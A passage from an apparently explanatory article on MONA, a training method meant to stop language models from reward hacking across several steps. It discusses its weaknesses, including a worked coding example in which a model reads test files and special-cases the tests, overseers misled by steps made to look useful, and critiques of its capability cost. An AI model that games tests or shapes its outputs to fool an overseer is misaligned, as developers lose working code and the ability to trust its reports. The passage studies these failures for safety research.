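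The trap version of the earlier coding task illustrates this weakness if a trainer applies MONA and the overseer approves equally of every step before the last. The model still reads the test file in 30 percent of answers, and its chance of avoiding the wrong turn on the honest route stays at 45 percent. The final choices still receive the verifier's reward, so the model learns to special-case the tests whenever it has read them and to finish correctly whenever it has avoided the wrong turn. Hacks end up as 30 percent of all answers and honest solutions as 0.7 × 0.45 = 31.5 percent. The hacked share of accepted answers rises from 39 to 49 percent, even though no early step received credit for a hack. Outcome reward would at least have taught the model to avoid the wrong turn. To do better, the overseer would have to recognise the right method, disapprove of reading the tests, or catch the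 special-casing itself.

The effect of myopic optimization also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the model could react to. By this definition, a mathematical answer that receives one score at the end is a single step, however many lines of reasoning it contains. Rollouts within such an answer only divide credit inside that step, which MONA permits. To block credit between lines of reasoning, an overseer would have to judge each line separately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

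The overseer can also be wrong. A model trained for approval has an incentive to make its step look useful, and the MONA paper notes that letting the model explain the step can make single-step hacking more likely. If the overseer delegates the judgement to better forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, they might foresee that a step will lead to a successful hack and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it works. A series of steps that each look sensible could also add up to a hack by accident, so MONA removes an incentive to hack but does not guarantee that the model won't.

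### Whether developers would accept the cost

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought it was enough to monitor those systems and correct individual hacks.

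The experiments don't show how large this drawback would be for language models, because the researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to observe. In the comments on the blog post, one reader asks for tests on tasks not chosen for that purpose. According to the reply, the team had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Another reader suggests comparing MONA with letting the overseer model choose each action, which would show how much the training adds.

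Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, rejects MONA mainly because of this loss of capability, and secondarily because training on short-term rewards might still produce a system with long-term goals. Byrnes considers current training on human feedback and on verifiable rewards to be partly MONA-like, and thinks this has limited the damage so far. Developers may give up this protection as they trade safety for capability. One commenter expects the period over which training assigns credit to grow to a year or more, because many valuable tasks can't easily be divided into short pieces.

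Better step-level credit would make such long tasks easier to train on. Rollouts could therefore contribute indirectly to multi-step hacking by making it practical to reward models for outcomes many steps away, even if the rollouts never change which behaviour the verifier scores highest.
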